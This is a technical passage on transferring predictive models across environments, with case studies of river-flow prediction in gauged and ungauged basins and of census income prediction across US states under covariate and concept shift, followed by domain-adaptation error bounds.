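Funato and Sawada used 87 Japanese basins to test a newer way of borrowing information from gauged basins. They ran 43 uncalibrated conceptual models, averaged the results with weights fitted to each gauged basin, and trained a small network to correct the remaining error. For an ungauged basin, they either copied the weights from the nearest gauged basin or estimated the weights by regression on basin attributes.

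They compared both versions with a long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM reads the weather one day at a time and carries a memory forward, which lets it keep track of things like accumulated snow. They trained it on all the gauged basins together. The targets were always the same 17 basins, and the sources were drawn at random from the other 70. The table gives the median NSE over the 17 targets, after averaging each target's score over 100 draws:

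| Gauged basins | Nearest donor | Regression on attributes | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | -0.17 | -0.61 | -0.28 |
| 10 | -0.07 | 0.37 | -0.14 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.48 | -0.61 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.50 | -1.01 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.55 | -0.17 |
| 70 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

With 10 or more basins, regression outperforms the nearest donor, the opposite of the French result. Funato and Sawada credit their large and diverse training set. Gauge density probably also contributes. France had roughly one gauge per 600 square kilometres in the 2008 study, whereas Japan's 70 gauges come to about one per 5,400, so the nearest donor was often much farther away. Another difference is that the donor method copies more than 200 weights from one basin, including any noise in them, while the regression first condenses the weights to three numbers per basin.

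The LSTM had a worse Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) with 30 basins than with 3. Funato and Sawada attribute this to overfitting, but NSE probably exaggerates the decline because it has no lower limit, so a few very poor draws can greatly reduce the average. On a similar score based on absolute errors, the LSTM was no worse with 30. It also used default settings from a study of far more basins, which may not suit a small sample.

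Another experiment drew all the source basins from one of five regions of Japan at a time and kept the same 17 targets. Comparing the regions means reading down a column of the error matrix, averaged over the 17 targets. For most regions, accuracy was only slightly lower than with 15 basins drawn from the whole country. The exceptions were mainly the snowy northern regions, Hokkaido and Tohoku. Nearest-donor models from Tohoku had clearly lower NSE, and models from both regions did badly on another common score. Models from the west, where snow matters less, had no such drop. The regression version varied much less between regions, while the LSTM was less accurate overall and more erratic.

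Snow is a plausible explanation. In a snowy basin, winter precipitation reaches the river in spring, so weights fitted to that delay will be wrong where winter precipitation falls as rain and runs off within days. But the experiment can't rule out other differences between the regions, and each region supplied only about 14 basins.

### Training on one basin or on many

Conceptual models and the more physically detailed process-based models usually perform best when calibrated to each basin separately, where a flow record exists. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, argue that LSTMs should instead be trained on many basins together. They examined 150 papers from 2021 to 2023 that trained LSTMs to predict flow, and found that 122 had used individual basins.

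Their own data came from 531 basins in CAMELS, a public collection of US basins with little human interference. They trained one LSTM on all the basins together and another 531 on one basin each, tuning the settings for every basin separately. They trained on flows from 1999 to 2008 and tested on flows from 1989 to 1999. They trained ten copies of every model to reduce the influence of the random seed. The shared network had higher NSE scores overall than the single-basin networks. On 489 of the same basins, two traditional models scored higher when fitted to one basin at a time than when fitted to all of them together.

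They also divided the 531 basins at random into groups of roughly 11 to 266 and trained a model on each group. The median NSE rose with group size up to the full set, so training on more than 531 basins would probably raise it further. Groups of basins from the same region, or with similar attributes, did better than random groups of the same size, but none of these groupings did better than training on all 531 basins.

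Every model in these comparisons was tested on the same basins it was trained on, but in different years, so the results are home errors. They show that data from other basins can improve predictions for a basin that already has a record, but not how any of the models would do in an unseen basin. The Japanese and French results do concern unseen basins. In the French work, researchers treated gauged basins as if they had no record.

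In some basins, a model trained on less data was significantly better than the shared model, but Kratzert and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which basins. Neither scores from the training and validation years nor basin attributes were enough, even though every basin had years of flow data.

Wood (2025), in *Never train a process-based hydrology model on a single basin?*, has since extended the same idea to calibrating process-based models. These models may also be catching up with deep learning in accuracy, since *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026) reports one that matches it on three continents.

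### Floods above the model's ceiling

One advantage of many-basin training follows directly from the network's arithmetic. The last layer of these LSTMs computes

$$\hat y=b+\sum_i W_i h_i,$$

where the $h_i$ are the network's internal values for that day, and $b$ and the $W_i$ are constants fixed by training. Every $h_i$ lies between -1 and 1, so no weather, however extreme, can push the prediction above $b+\sum_i |W_i|$. Training on larger flows leads to larger weights and raises this ceiling.

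Kratzert and colleagues calculated each model's ceiling and counted the observed flows above it in the test years. Across all 531 basins, only 10 flows exceeded the shared model's ceiling, while more than 6,300 exceeded the ceilings of the single-basin models. Those 6,300 flows amount to only about 1.2 days per basin per year, but they are the highest flows, which matter most for flood warnings. A high ceiling does not guarantee good flood predictions, and the shared model still missed some extreme events.

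This is a coverage problem, similar to that of the random forest that could not predict a lottery value higher than any in its training data. The flow counts come from basins in the training data, but the same limit applies in new basins. A network trained only on small flows cannot predict the floods of a much wetter basin, while one trained on large flows can at least output small values.

### A dispute about the global model

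In *Does Multiple Basin Training Strategy Guarantee Superior Machine Learning Performance*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) replied to the 2024 paper by comparing published results from a global LSTM, which Google had trained on 5,680 basins, with results from regional and single-basin models. A regional model had a higher NSE than the global model at 29 of 32 US gauges, and single-basin models did at 26. In Great Britain, the regional model outperformed the global one at all 139 gauges. They conclude that training on more basins does not necessarily make a model better.

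Kratzert (2025), in *Review comments (v2)*, answered that nobody had claimed they always would, and that the comparison was unfair. The regional models used high-quality local weather data, while the global model had to rely on data available worldwide. Tran and colleagues replied that practitioners do face this choice. That is a good reason for a British forecaster to prefer the British model, but it doesn't show whether the extra basins did any harm. A second referee also doubted that the comparison could isolate the effect of the training strategy.

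Tran and colleagues also trained single-basin models for 609 sites around the world. The best of five versions beat the global model at 280 sites, or 46 per cent. But they picked the best version at each site after seeing the test scores, which favours the single-basin side. The two strongest versions whose separate results they report won at 39 and 35 per cent of the sites. On the other hand, they had not tuned any of the settings. (A sixth version won at 81 per cent, but it used recent flow measurements as an input, which an ungauged basin doesn't have.)

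Kratzert raised a more important objection, that the test effectively compared single-basin models that had local flow records with a global model that did not. If so, the test compared the global model's transfer error with the local models' home error, and a model trained entirely on other basins matched or beat the local models at 54 per cent of the sites, even with the local version chosen in hindsight. That would be much stronger evidence for training on many basins than anything in the 2024 paper, which tested models only on basins they had trained on.

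### Giving the network a description of the basin

The same storm produces different flows in different basins, which is concept shift when weather is the only input. To address this, *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* (2019) gave a single network a description of each basin along with the weather. *The Proper Care and Feeding of CAMELS* (2019) lists 27 attributes used this way, including average precipitation and aridity, the ratio of the water that could evaporate to precipitation. Most current models receive the same fixed attributes with each day's weather.

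Let $f_e(x)$ be the best prediction for basin $e$ from recent weather $x$, and let $a_e$ be the basin's attributes. If the attributes capture everything relevant, there is a single function $g$ such that

$$f_e(x)=g(x,a_e)$$

for every basin. What was concept shift becomes covariate shift, just as measuring building height could do for street pollution. A network trained on basins that get 20 and 60 per cent of their precipitation as snow may then interpolate to one that gets 40 per cent. For a basin with 90 per cent it would have to extrapolate. With only one source basin the attributes are constant, so the network can't learn what they do.

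Long flow records do little to help a model learn how a basin's attributes affect flow. The 531 US basins supply about 1.7 million daily flows for training, but only 531 different combinations of the 27 attributes. With so few combinations, a flexible network can use the attributes to identify each basin and reproduce its behaviour without learning how aridity or soil affects flow.

*Accurate Hydrologic Modeling Using Less Information* (2019) shows that a model needs only an identifier for each basin when it predicts flow in basins it was trained on. Adding basin attributes to an LSTM raised its median NSE from 0.59 to 0.73. Replacing them with an arbitrary code for each basin, learned during training, also gave 0.73, and using both gave no further gain. The code is useless in an ungauged basin, because learning it requires flow data. These results may also explain why the shared river models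 improved with extra basins, while the crowd counter BL got worse on both ShanghaiTech datasets after joint training. The river network's inputs distinguish one basin from another, but BL had no label for the dataset a photograph came from.

Heudorfer, Gupta and Loritz (2025), in *Are Deep Learning Models in Hydrology Entity Aware?*, tested whether the attributes help in unseen basins. They trained LSTMs on 80 per cent of the 531 basins and tested them on the rest, rotating until every basin had been left out once. One version used the 27 attributes, another used averages and standard deviations of the basin's weather instead, and a third had no description of the basin. Both descriptions clearly improved predictions in basins the models had trained on, but the advantage nearly vanished in unseen basins, where the version with the 27 attributes remained slightly ahead.

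The Japanese regression on attributes did far better in unseen basins than the nearest donor basin, but that comparison is less demanding than the one by Heudorfer and colleagues. It compared a method that used data from many basins with one that used data from a single donor, whereas Heudorfer and colleagues trained all three networks on the same basins and changed only how those basins were described.

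Better attributes might help more. Do Nascimento, Rudlang and colleagues (2026) found that more detailed geological information consistently improved predictions in ungauged basins. In basins where underground processes matter, it improved predictions of the general pattern of flow even when the gain in NSE was small. This fits the earlier French finding that poor descriptions of the underground made it hard to find suitable donors.

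### Dams, transfers and other missing inputs

Weather records and standard attributes omit some of what controls a river, such as dams, which can hold back a flood and release the water weeks later. *Continental-scale streamflow modeling of basins with reservoirs* (2021) trained LSTMs on basins with one degree of reservoir influence and tested them on basins with another. As a control, it also tested models on new basins from the same category as the training basins, since accuracy could drop on any new basin. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, models trained on the nearly natural CAMELS basins worked well on other CAMELS basins but poorly on rivers with reservoirs or dams.

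In southern Africa, *Towards Operational Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin* (2026) found that LSTMs struggled to capture the river's behaviour. The basin crosses national borders and data are scarce, and the paper suggests that water transfers to or from other basins may be part of the problem. Training on more basins from elsewhere would not provide data on when people move water into or out of the Limpopo.

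*Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) reports a median NSE of 0.43 in unseen basins both for an LSTM trained on 278 US basins and for one trained on 928 basins worldwide. Both scored lower there than in the basins used for training. The equal scores do not mean that the two training sets are equally good, because the US model was tested on US basins and the global model on basins worldwide. Comparing the training sets would require testing both models on the same unseen basins.

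A gauge farther downstream can supply some of the missing information. In *Evaluating Transformer and LSTM Frameworks for Prediction in Ungauged Basins*, Akinrele, Halgren and colleagues (2026) predicted upstream flow with two kinds of neural network, and adding downstream information substantially improved both. The US National Water Model simulated the flows, so the test did not include the measurement errors of real gauges. Downstream flow is partly an effect of upstream flow, like the sensor reading in the street example, so a network that has learned to rely on it could make large errors on a river with a dam between the two points.

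## Predicting income across US states

Two people with the same job, education and working hours can earn very different amounts because they live in different states. To study this, researchers mostly use ACS Income, a standard extract of the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. According to *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), it includes only working people aged 16 or over with an income of at least 100 dollars. A common version has about 1.6 million people, nine inputs (including age, sex, education, occupation and weekly hours) and 51 environments, covering the 50 states and Puerto Rico.

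Some studies use regression to predict the logarithm of income, so an error of 0.1 means the prediction is about 10 per cent too high or too low, whatever the person earns. Many others use classification to predict only whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars.

### Adding Puerto Rico's data to California's

In *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024) predicted log income with XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. They trained it on a growing sample from California, then added people from Puerto Rico, and tracked the mean squared error in other states, including Texas and Washington. For training, they had the inputs from the target state but not the incomes. They compared three ways of combining the data: weighting everyone equally, giving each person an importance weight, and their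 own method, which gives each source a single weight.

The paper plots the errors as curves but doesn't give the numerical values. The Puerto Rican data raised the error when the weights were equal, and the paper offers its own weights as a robust alternative.

More data usually reduce error, so the rise needs explaining. Suppose a model only has to estimate the average log income of one group, within which individual log incomes have variance 1. California's average equals the target's, and Puerto Rico's is 0.5 lower. These numbers are invented:

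| Training data | Expected excess error |
|---|---|
| 100 Californians | 0.0100 |
| 100 Californians and 100 Puerto Ricans, equal weights | 0.0675 |
| The same 200 people, 3.7 per cent of the weight on Puerto Rico | 0.0096 |

Doubling the sample halves the sampling noise from 0.01 to 0.005, but the estimate is now 0.25 too low on average, which adds 0.0625 to the squared error. With the best weights, the Puerto Rican data help very slightly. A poor source therefore hurts the estimate by getting too much weight, and pooling all the data weights each source in proportion to its size.

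### Importance weighting

The standard correction for covariate shift is importance weighting. It multiplies each training case's error by

$$w(x)=\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)},$$

where $p_t(x)$ and $p_s(x)$ are how common the inputs $x$ are in the target and in the source. If graduates make up 40 per cent of the source and 20 per cent of the target, each graduate counts 0.5 times and each non-graduate 1.33 times. The weighted source data then have the target's mix of people. If the relation of income to the inputs is the same in both places, the average weighted error in the source equals the average error in the target, so minimising one minimises the other. In practice, analysts often estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell source cases from target cases.

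Importance weighting cannot correct concept shift. Suppose graduates in the target earn 30 per cent less than graduates with identical inputs in the source. Weighting changes how much graduates count in training, but their incomes in the training data still come from the source, so the model's predictions for graduates in the target are about 43 per cent too high.

The method also needs overlap between the source and the target. If nobody in the source has an occupation that appears in the target, the weight for that occupation is undefined. If the occupation is merely rare in the source, the weights become very unequal. For example, if 10 of 1,000 source cases come from a group that makes up half of the target, each of the 10 gets a weight of 50 and each of the others about 0.5. The usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, then gives about 40 instead of 1,000.

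*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) tests importance weighting on real data, though the outcome is a class rather than a number. Its model was trained on 103,021 people in New York and tested on 4,899 in South Dakota. For each person, the method returns a set of possible classes that should contain the right one 80 per cent of the time. The sets fell short of 80 per cent without weights, and importance weights closed only part of the gap, as one would expect if covariate shift were only part of the difference between the two states.

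### Many small random changes

Most corrections assume that a shift leaves part of the distribution unchanged. Importance weighting assumes that the outcome's relation to the inputs stays fixed, and the invariance methods described for the linear model look for a relation that stays fixed. Jeong and Rothenhäusler, in a paper published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in February 2026, call such shifts sparse, as on the three invented streets, where only the sensor noise changed. They propose a model for dense shifts, in which many small random changes affect every part of the distribution.

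The model divides the target's joint distribution of inputs and outcome into $m$ regions of equal probability. One region might hold full-time nurses of about 40 who earn between 60,000 and 65,000 dollars. To produce source $k$'s distribution, the model multiplies the probability of each region $j$ by a random positive number $W^k_j$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Because income helps define the regions, this changes both how many people have given inputs and what those people earn. The multipliers are independent across regions, but those of two sources can be correlated, since California may resemble Washington more than it resembles Pennsylvania.

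Let $\phi$ be any quantity with finite variance that can be computed from one person's record, such as age, log income or a fixed model's squared error. Write $E_0[\phi]$ for its average in the target and $\hat E_k[\phi]$ for its average in the data from source $k$. The limit theorem is that, as the number of regions grows and the sample sizes grow faster,

$$\sqrt m\,\big(\hat E_1[\phi]-E_0[\phi],\;\dots,\;\hat E_K[\phi]-E_0[\phi]\big)\;\to\; N\big(0,\ \mathrm{Var}_0(\phi)\,\Sigma\big),$$

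$$\Sigma_{jk}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W^j,W^k)}{E[W^j]\,E[W^k]}.$$

The gaps between the sources' averages and the target's average are approximately normal and centred on zero. The matrix $\Sigma/m$ is the covariance between environments. Its diagonal measures how far each source is from the target, and its off-diagonal entries measure whether two sources tend to differ from the target in the same direction.

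Because the same $\Sigma$ applies to every quantity $\phi$, an analyst can estimate it from age, education and hours, which are known in the target, and apply it to income, which is not. In the random model, a source whose inputs differ a lot from the target's probably also differs a lot in how income depends on those inputs. Covariate shift implies no such connection.

Random changes also partly cancel. Suppose a normally distributed quantity has standard deviation 1 across 100 regions, and each $W$ is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The quantity's average then typically moves by about 0.05. If an adversary instead put all the 1.5s on the regions with above-average values, the average would move by 0.40. Jeong and Rothenhäusler argue that methods designed for such worst-case shifts are too cautious when shifts are random.

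### The best weights for two sources

If source $k$ gets weight $\beta_k$ and the weights add up to 1, then for a quantity with variance 1, the difference between the weighted average of the sources and the target's average has variance $\beta^\top\Sigma\beta/m$. The best weights for estimating the target's average minimise this variance. Jeong and Rothenhäusler also prove that, for models fitted by minimising a smooth loss, the expected excess error in the target is proportional to the same expression, so the same weights are best for training.

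Consider two sources and four uncorrelated inputs, each scaled to have variance 1. The entries are invented differences between the source's average and the target's:

| Input | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Education | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Weekly hours | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Share of women | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The average squared difference is 0.01 for A and 0.04 for B, and these estimate the two variances. The average product of the two columns is zero, which estimates their covariance. With variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, the best weight on A is

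$$\beta_A=\frac{b-c}{a+b-2c}=\frac{0.04}{0.05}=0.8.$$

The value of B depends heavily on the covariance:

| Covariance | Best weight on A | Squared error, best weights | Squared error, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.71 | 0.0043 | 0.0075 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.0080 | 0.0125 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.0100 | 0.0175 |

Source A alone gives an error of 0.0100. When the covariance is zero, adding B with equal weight raises the error by a quarter, whereas adding it with a weight of 0.2 lowers the error by a fifth. B helps even more if it tends to miss in the opposite direction to A, even though it is no closer to the target. In the last row, B doesn't help because it mostly repeats A's mistakes. At higher covariances, its best weight would be negative. In that case, Jeong and Rothenhäusler restrict the weights to zero or more, because training with negative weights may not have a well-defined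 solution.

The precision of the estimated weights depends on the number of inputs compared, and surveying more people cannot make up for having too few inputs. Jeong and Rothenhäusler show that ordinary regression tests apply, with each input treated as one observation. Four inputs and two sources therefore leave only three degrees of freedom. If the inputs are correlated, the analyst has to transform them first.

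### Choosing which states to survey

Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Data quality or data quantity?*, extended the model to include sampling noise and used it to decide where to collect data. They wanted to predict log income in California but knew the incomes of only 30 Californians. A random forest trained on those 30 had an MSE of 0.73, equivalent to an error in income of more than a factor of two. They could add 1,000 people from one of ten other states to the training data.

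Suppose a source is at distance $a$ from the target, measured as in the example above, and supplies $n$ cases. In their formula it is then worth as much as

$$\frac{1}{a+1/n}$$

cases from the target itself. A thousand people from source A, with $a=0.01$, are worth about 91 local people, and a million would be worth only 100. A thousand people from source B are worth about 24. This is why a large, distant source can be valuable to someone with 30 local cases and nearly worthless to someone with 3,000.

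Using only average inputs, the method favoured New York and New Jersey over Pennsylvania and Ohio, and the favoured states did give better predictions. On average, training with the estimated weights never did worse than simple pooling. A second experiment targeted the whole country using data from only five large states. Sampling equally from all five did better than sampling from any one of them, and sampling in the proportions the method recommended did much better still.

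Zhang and Rothenhäusler note that the estimates are unstable in small samples and that the method requires more inputs than candidate sources. They also note that the theory does not cover random forests, so its predictions of how much the error will fall may be wrong, although the ranking of the states was still accurate.

### Evidence from 44 human tissues

Jeong and Rothenhäusler's main evidence for dense shifts comes from GTEx, a project that measured gene activity in 44 tissues from 450 donors. They treated each tissue as an environment, drew 1,000 random pairs of genes, and calculated how strongly each pair varied together in each tissue. If the random model holds, plotting one tissue's 1,000 values against another's should give a sloping cloud of points when the tissues are correlated and a shapeless cloud when they are unrelated. A straight line fitted to the points had an $R^2$ of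 0.708 for one pair of tissues and 0.017 for another.

This is weak support for the model in particular, because almost any theory would predict that similar tissues resemble each other. Some of the samples also came from the same donors. A more distinctive prediction of the model is that the standardised differences follow a normal distribution, which Jeong and Rothenhäusler found when they compared several tissues with the brain's cortex.

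They then estimated the weights that best reproduce the cortex from four other tissues. The weights were 0.78 for the frontal cortex, 0.17 for the cerebellum, and 0.05 and almost exactly zero for two kinds of fat tissue. These weights halved the squared mismatch compared with equal weights. They plotted the remaining mismatches against the fitted values and against a normal distribution, and neither plot showed a clear departure from the model. In the published summary, the middle half of the mismatches is also consistent with the model. But the largest mismatch is about 4.1 standard errors, which would happen in only about one in 25 samples of 1,000 normal values, so the tails may be slightly too heavy.

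*Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) uses a similar diagnostic that also shows how large the shift is. It divides each difference between source and target averages by its ordinary sampling error. The results are roughly normal, with variance 1 if there is no shift and a larger variance under the random model. If the shift has variance 0.0001, the variance of the results is 1.5 when each sample has 10,000 people and 51 when each has a million. In census-sized data, even a shift this small therefore adds far more variance than sampling noise does.

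Neither diagnostic checks the step that matters most for income, which is inferring differences in what people with the same inputs earn from differences in the inputs. Checking that step would require income data from the target state. According to Zhang and Rothenhäusler, *Beyond Reweighting* provides such a check across 650 studies at 65 sites and supports the model. But the teams in those replication studies all followed a shared protocol, so differences between the studies are more likely to be small and accidental than differences between two economies.

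Jeong and Rothenhäusler's practical advice also suggests that the model is only approximate. They recommend estimating the weights with inputs known to be related to income, although in theory any inputs would do because they all share the same $\Sigma$. They also expect real shifts to combine sparse and dense changes.

### How much of the loss is concept shift?

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measures how much of a model's loss between environments comes from each kind of shift. Its benchmark, WhyShift, uses the income data and four other tabular datasets. All the outcomes are classes, and for income the class is whether someone earns at least 50,000 dollars.

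The splitting method also works for regression, as an invented example shows. It takes one model trained in the source:

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Share of graduates | 20% | 50% |
| MSE for graduates | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| MSE for everyone else | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Overall MSE | 0.14 | 0.26 |

The method builds a shared population, concentrated on inputs that are common in both places. Its density is proportional to $p_s p_t/(p_s+p_t)$, which here makes 32 per cent of it graduates. The error then rises in three steps:

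1. Moving from the source's mix of people to the shared mix, with the source's incomes, raises it from 0.140 to 0.163.
2. Switching to the target's incomes, with the shared mix, raises it to 0.209.
3. Moving to the target's mix raises it to 0.260.

The first and third steps are covariate shift and add up to 0.075. The second is concept shift and accounts for 0.045, or 38 per cent of the loss. The split depends on the choice of shared population. Concept shift would account for 30 per cent of the loss if the second step used the source's mix, and 50 per cent if it used the target's.

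Accuracy fell by 10.3 percentage points between California and Puerto Rico, and Liu and colleagues attribute 89 per cent of that drop to concept shift. Across 169 pairs of environments from the five datasets, they report in one place that concept shift was the main cause in 80 per cent of pairs, and in another that it caused more than half the loss in 87.2 per cent. They selected only pairs that lost more than 8 points, so these figures may not hold for typical pairs of states. The method also splits the raw loss rather than the excess error, so if incomes in the target are harder to predict from the same inputs, it counts that as concept shift.

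Covariate shift can reduce accuracy just as much. Liu and colleagues also created an artificial shift within California by training on mostly younger people and testing on mostly older people. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and none of the loss came from concept shift.

They traced much of the Puerto Rican loss to a missing input, each person's English proficiency. The relation of income to the inputs differed most among college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education, where language matters. Adding English proficiency reduced the loss from 10.3 points to 2.1. The extra input let the model account for most of the concept shift, much as a better geological description of a river basin does. It did not significantly change the loss between California and South Dakota.

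The result fits the random model poorly, because a single unrecorded variable explains most of the shift between the two places in Jeong and Rothenhäusler's own experiment. Their weights can still work in that experiment if Puerto Rico's recorded inputs are also unusual. They would fail for a state whose workers matched the target's in age, education and hours but earned half as much.

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) used the same 50,000-dollar threshold to compare how likely the distributions of the inputs and the outcome were to shift between states, not how much each shift added to the error. It found that a shift in the inputs was about a hundred times as likely as a shift in the outcome. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, but the outcome shift here is a change in the overall share of high earners, which is not the same as concept shift,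 and a more likely shift does not necessarily add more error.

### Newer tests and mixed models

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) covered far more pairs, with 7,650 shifts across three census tasks, one for each off-diagonal cell of three 51-by-51 error matrices. Like Liu and colleagues, it attributes the frequency of concept shift in tabular data to missing variables, and it warns that the source data may provide little information about the target. To address this, it adds inputs produced by a language model.

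Other researchers have changed the random model. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies it to changes over time, with each period's random weights depending on those of earlier periods. The paper calls the underlying assumption strong. Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler, in *Learning Under Random Distributional Shifts* (2024), let the inputs change in any way and apply random shocks only to the relation between the inputs and the outcome. This drops the assumption that shifts in the inputs and shifts in that relation are similar in size.

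*Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) combines an ordinary covariate shift with random changes and uses the income data as a stress test, again with the 50,000-dollar threshold. Its estimates for target states were much more accurate than those from weighting alone, especially for Missouri, North Carolina and Tennessee. The gain was largest for pairs of states whose average inputs differed most. Its uncertainty intervals also improved, but for several states, including California, New York and Tennessee, they could still miss the true value more often than intended.

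## What can be known about a source before the target's outcomes are seen

Jeong and Rothenhäusler weight their sources by comparing inputs. This works only if states that differ more in age, education and hours also differ more in what similar people earn. Choosing a source without outcomes from the target always requires some assumption of this kind. The analyst still has evidence, including each model's home error, the target's inputs, and usually some facts about where and when each dataset was collected.

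### Home error

Suppose $Y=X^2$ exactly in every environment, and the analyst fits straight lines. One source has inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its best line is $x-\tfrac{1}{6}$. A second source has inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, and its best line is $3x-\tfrac{13}{6}$. Both lines have a home MSE of 1/180, or about 0.006, because the slope of $X^2$ changes at the same rate everywhere. In a target with inputs spread evenly between 2 and 3, their MSEs are about 17.3 and 1.34. At $x=2.5$, the true outcome is 6.25, and the lines predict 2.33 and 5.33.

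The relation between $X$ and $Y$ never changed, so this is pure covariate shift. An analyst who knew the target's inputs would probably pick the source closer to them, and would be right. But covariate shift alone doesn't justify that choice, because neither source has any data between 2 and 3.

A different relation reverses the result. Let $Y=X$ between 0 and 1 and again between 2 and 3, with a detour in the middle, where $Y=X+\sin(\pi(X-1))$. The line from the farther source is now exactly right in the target. The line from the nearer source is 0.64 too high everywhere, for an MSE of 0.41. (The home errors, 0 and 0.09, happen to favour the right source this time.)

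The nearer source would be a safe choice if the analyst knew that the relation always bends the same way, as a parabola does. Each fitted line would then cross the curve twice within its own data and stay below it after the second crossing (or above it, if the curve bends downwards). The line from the nearer source is at least as steep and starts closer to the curve, so it never predicts the target worse than the other line does. An analyst who knew that the relation was quadratic could fit a quadratic to either source and predict the target perfectly.

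### The target's inputs

The inputs can reveal missing coverage, but not the problem in the earlier street model. In that model, pollution is $Y=X_1+U$, where $X_1$ is traffic, and the sensor reading is $X_2=Y+V$. The models trained on the streets with the best and worst sensors give the sensor reading weights of 10/11 and 1/11, respectively.

Now take two new streets. On street A, $U$ has variance 1 and the sensor noise $V$ has variance 10. On street B, the variances are the other way round. On both streets $X_1$ has variance 1, $X_2$ has variance 12 and their average product is 1. Since everything is normal with mean zero, the inputs have exactly the same joint distribution on A and B. The mean squared error of a model with weight $w$ is $(1-w)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(U)+w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(V)$, which gives:

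| Source | Weight on the sensor | Error on street A | Error on street B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best sensor | 10/11 | 8.27 | 0.91 |
| Worst sensor | 1/11 | 0.91 | 8.27 |

The source that does better on street A does worse on street B, by a factor of nine on each street. The difference $X_2-X_1$ has variance 11 on both streets, but this is mostly sensor noise on A and mostly real pollution that traffic doesn't explain on B. Even a million more readings of traffic and the sensor would not show which of these accounts for most of the variance on a given street.

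An assumption about what stays fixed would settle which source to choose. If $U$ has variance 1 on every street, the sensor noise must have variance 10, and the analyst should choose the source with the worst sensor. If instead all the candidate targets have sensors with noise variance 1, $U$ must have variance 10, and the analyst should choose the other source. Both assumptions sound reasonable and fit the inputs equally well, but they lead to opposite choices.

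### Bounds based on the distance between environments

A large body of theory tries to limit how bad a transferred model can be by measuring how far apart the source and target are. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the best-known result, for classifiers with two classes. For any classifier in a given class of models, and leaving out a term for sampling error,

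$$\text{target error}\;\le\;\text{source error}+\tfrac12 d+\lambda.$$

Any two classifiers from the class disagree on some share of the source's cases and some share of the target's cases. Half the distance, $\tfrac12 d$, is the largest gap between those two shares for any pair. Because $d$ depends only on inputs, an analyst can estimate it without outcomes. Ben-David and colleagues show that estimating a simpler version of the distance amounts to training a classifier to tell source cases from target cases. The more easily the classifier separates them, the larger the distance. An older measure, the $L_1$ distance, counts every difference between the two distributions, including those that no model in the class would respond to, and nobody can estimate it reliably from finite samples.

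The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the class achieves. Computing it requires outcomes from the target. If $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in the class works well in both environments, even if the distance between their inputs is small.

For regression, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, replaced $d$ with a distance that works for other measures of error. Let $L_s(g,h)$ be the average loss between the predictions of two models $g$ and $h$ on the source's inputs, and $L_t(g,h)$ the same on the target's. The discrepancy is

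$$\mathrm{disc}(s,t)=\max_{g,h}\,\big|L_s(g,h)-L_t(g,h)\big|,$$

where $g$ and $h$ range over the class. Let $h_s$ and $h_t$ be the best models in the class for the source and the target. Then, for any model $h$ in the class,

$$\text{target error of }h\;\le\;\text{target error of }h_t+L_s(h,h_s)+\mathrm{disc}(s,t)+L_s(h_s,h_t).$$

The target error of $h$ is at most the error of $h_t$ plus the average distance between $h$ and $h_t$ on the target's inputs. Measuring that distance on the source's inputs instead changes it by at most the discrepancy. The distance from $h$ to $h_t$ is at most the distance from $h$ to $h_s$ plus the distance from $h_s$ to $h_t$. The loss must obey the triangle inequality for this argument to work, so it applies to absolute error but not to squared error.

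The error of $h_t$ measures how hard the target is to predict. Computing it requires target outcomes, but it is the same for every source, so it can't affect their ranking. The term $L_s(h,h_s)$ is estimation error, which shrinks with more source data. Of the two remaining terms, the analyst can estimate the discrepancy from inputs, but not the disagreement between the two best models, because $h_t$ is unknown.

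The bound from Mansour and colleagues is often tighter than Ben-David and colleagues' bound for classifiers. Suppose the inputs have the same distribution in both places and the best classifier for both is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Ben-David and colleagues' bound is 30 per cent, because $\lambda$ adds that error two more times. Mansour and colleagues' bound is 10 per cent, which equals the actual error. They point out that neither bound is always smaller.

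Streets A and B show how much the bound can depend on the disagreement term. The source with the worst sensor has the same input distribution as both streets, so the discrepancy is zero. For this source, the bound on mean absolute error is 0.76 on street A, which equals the actual error, and $0.76+0+0+2.17=2.93$ on street B, where the actual error is 2.29. The bound holds on both streets, but its two values differ only in the disagreement term, which can't be computed without target outcomes.

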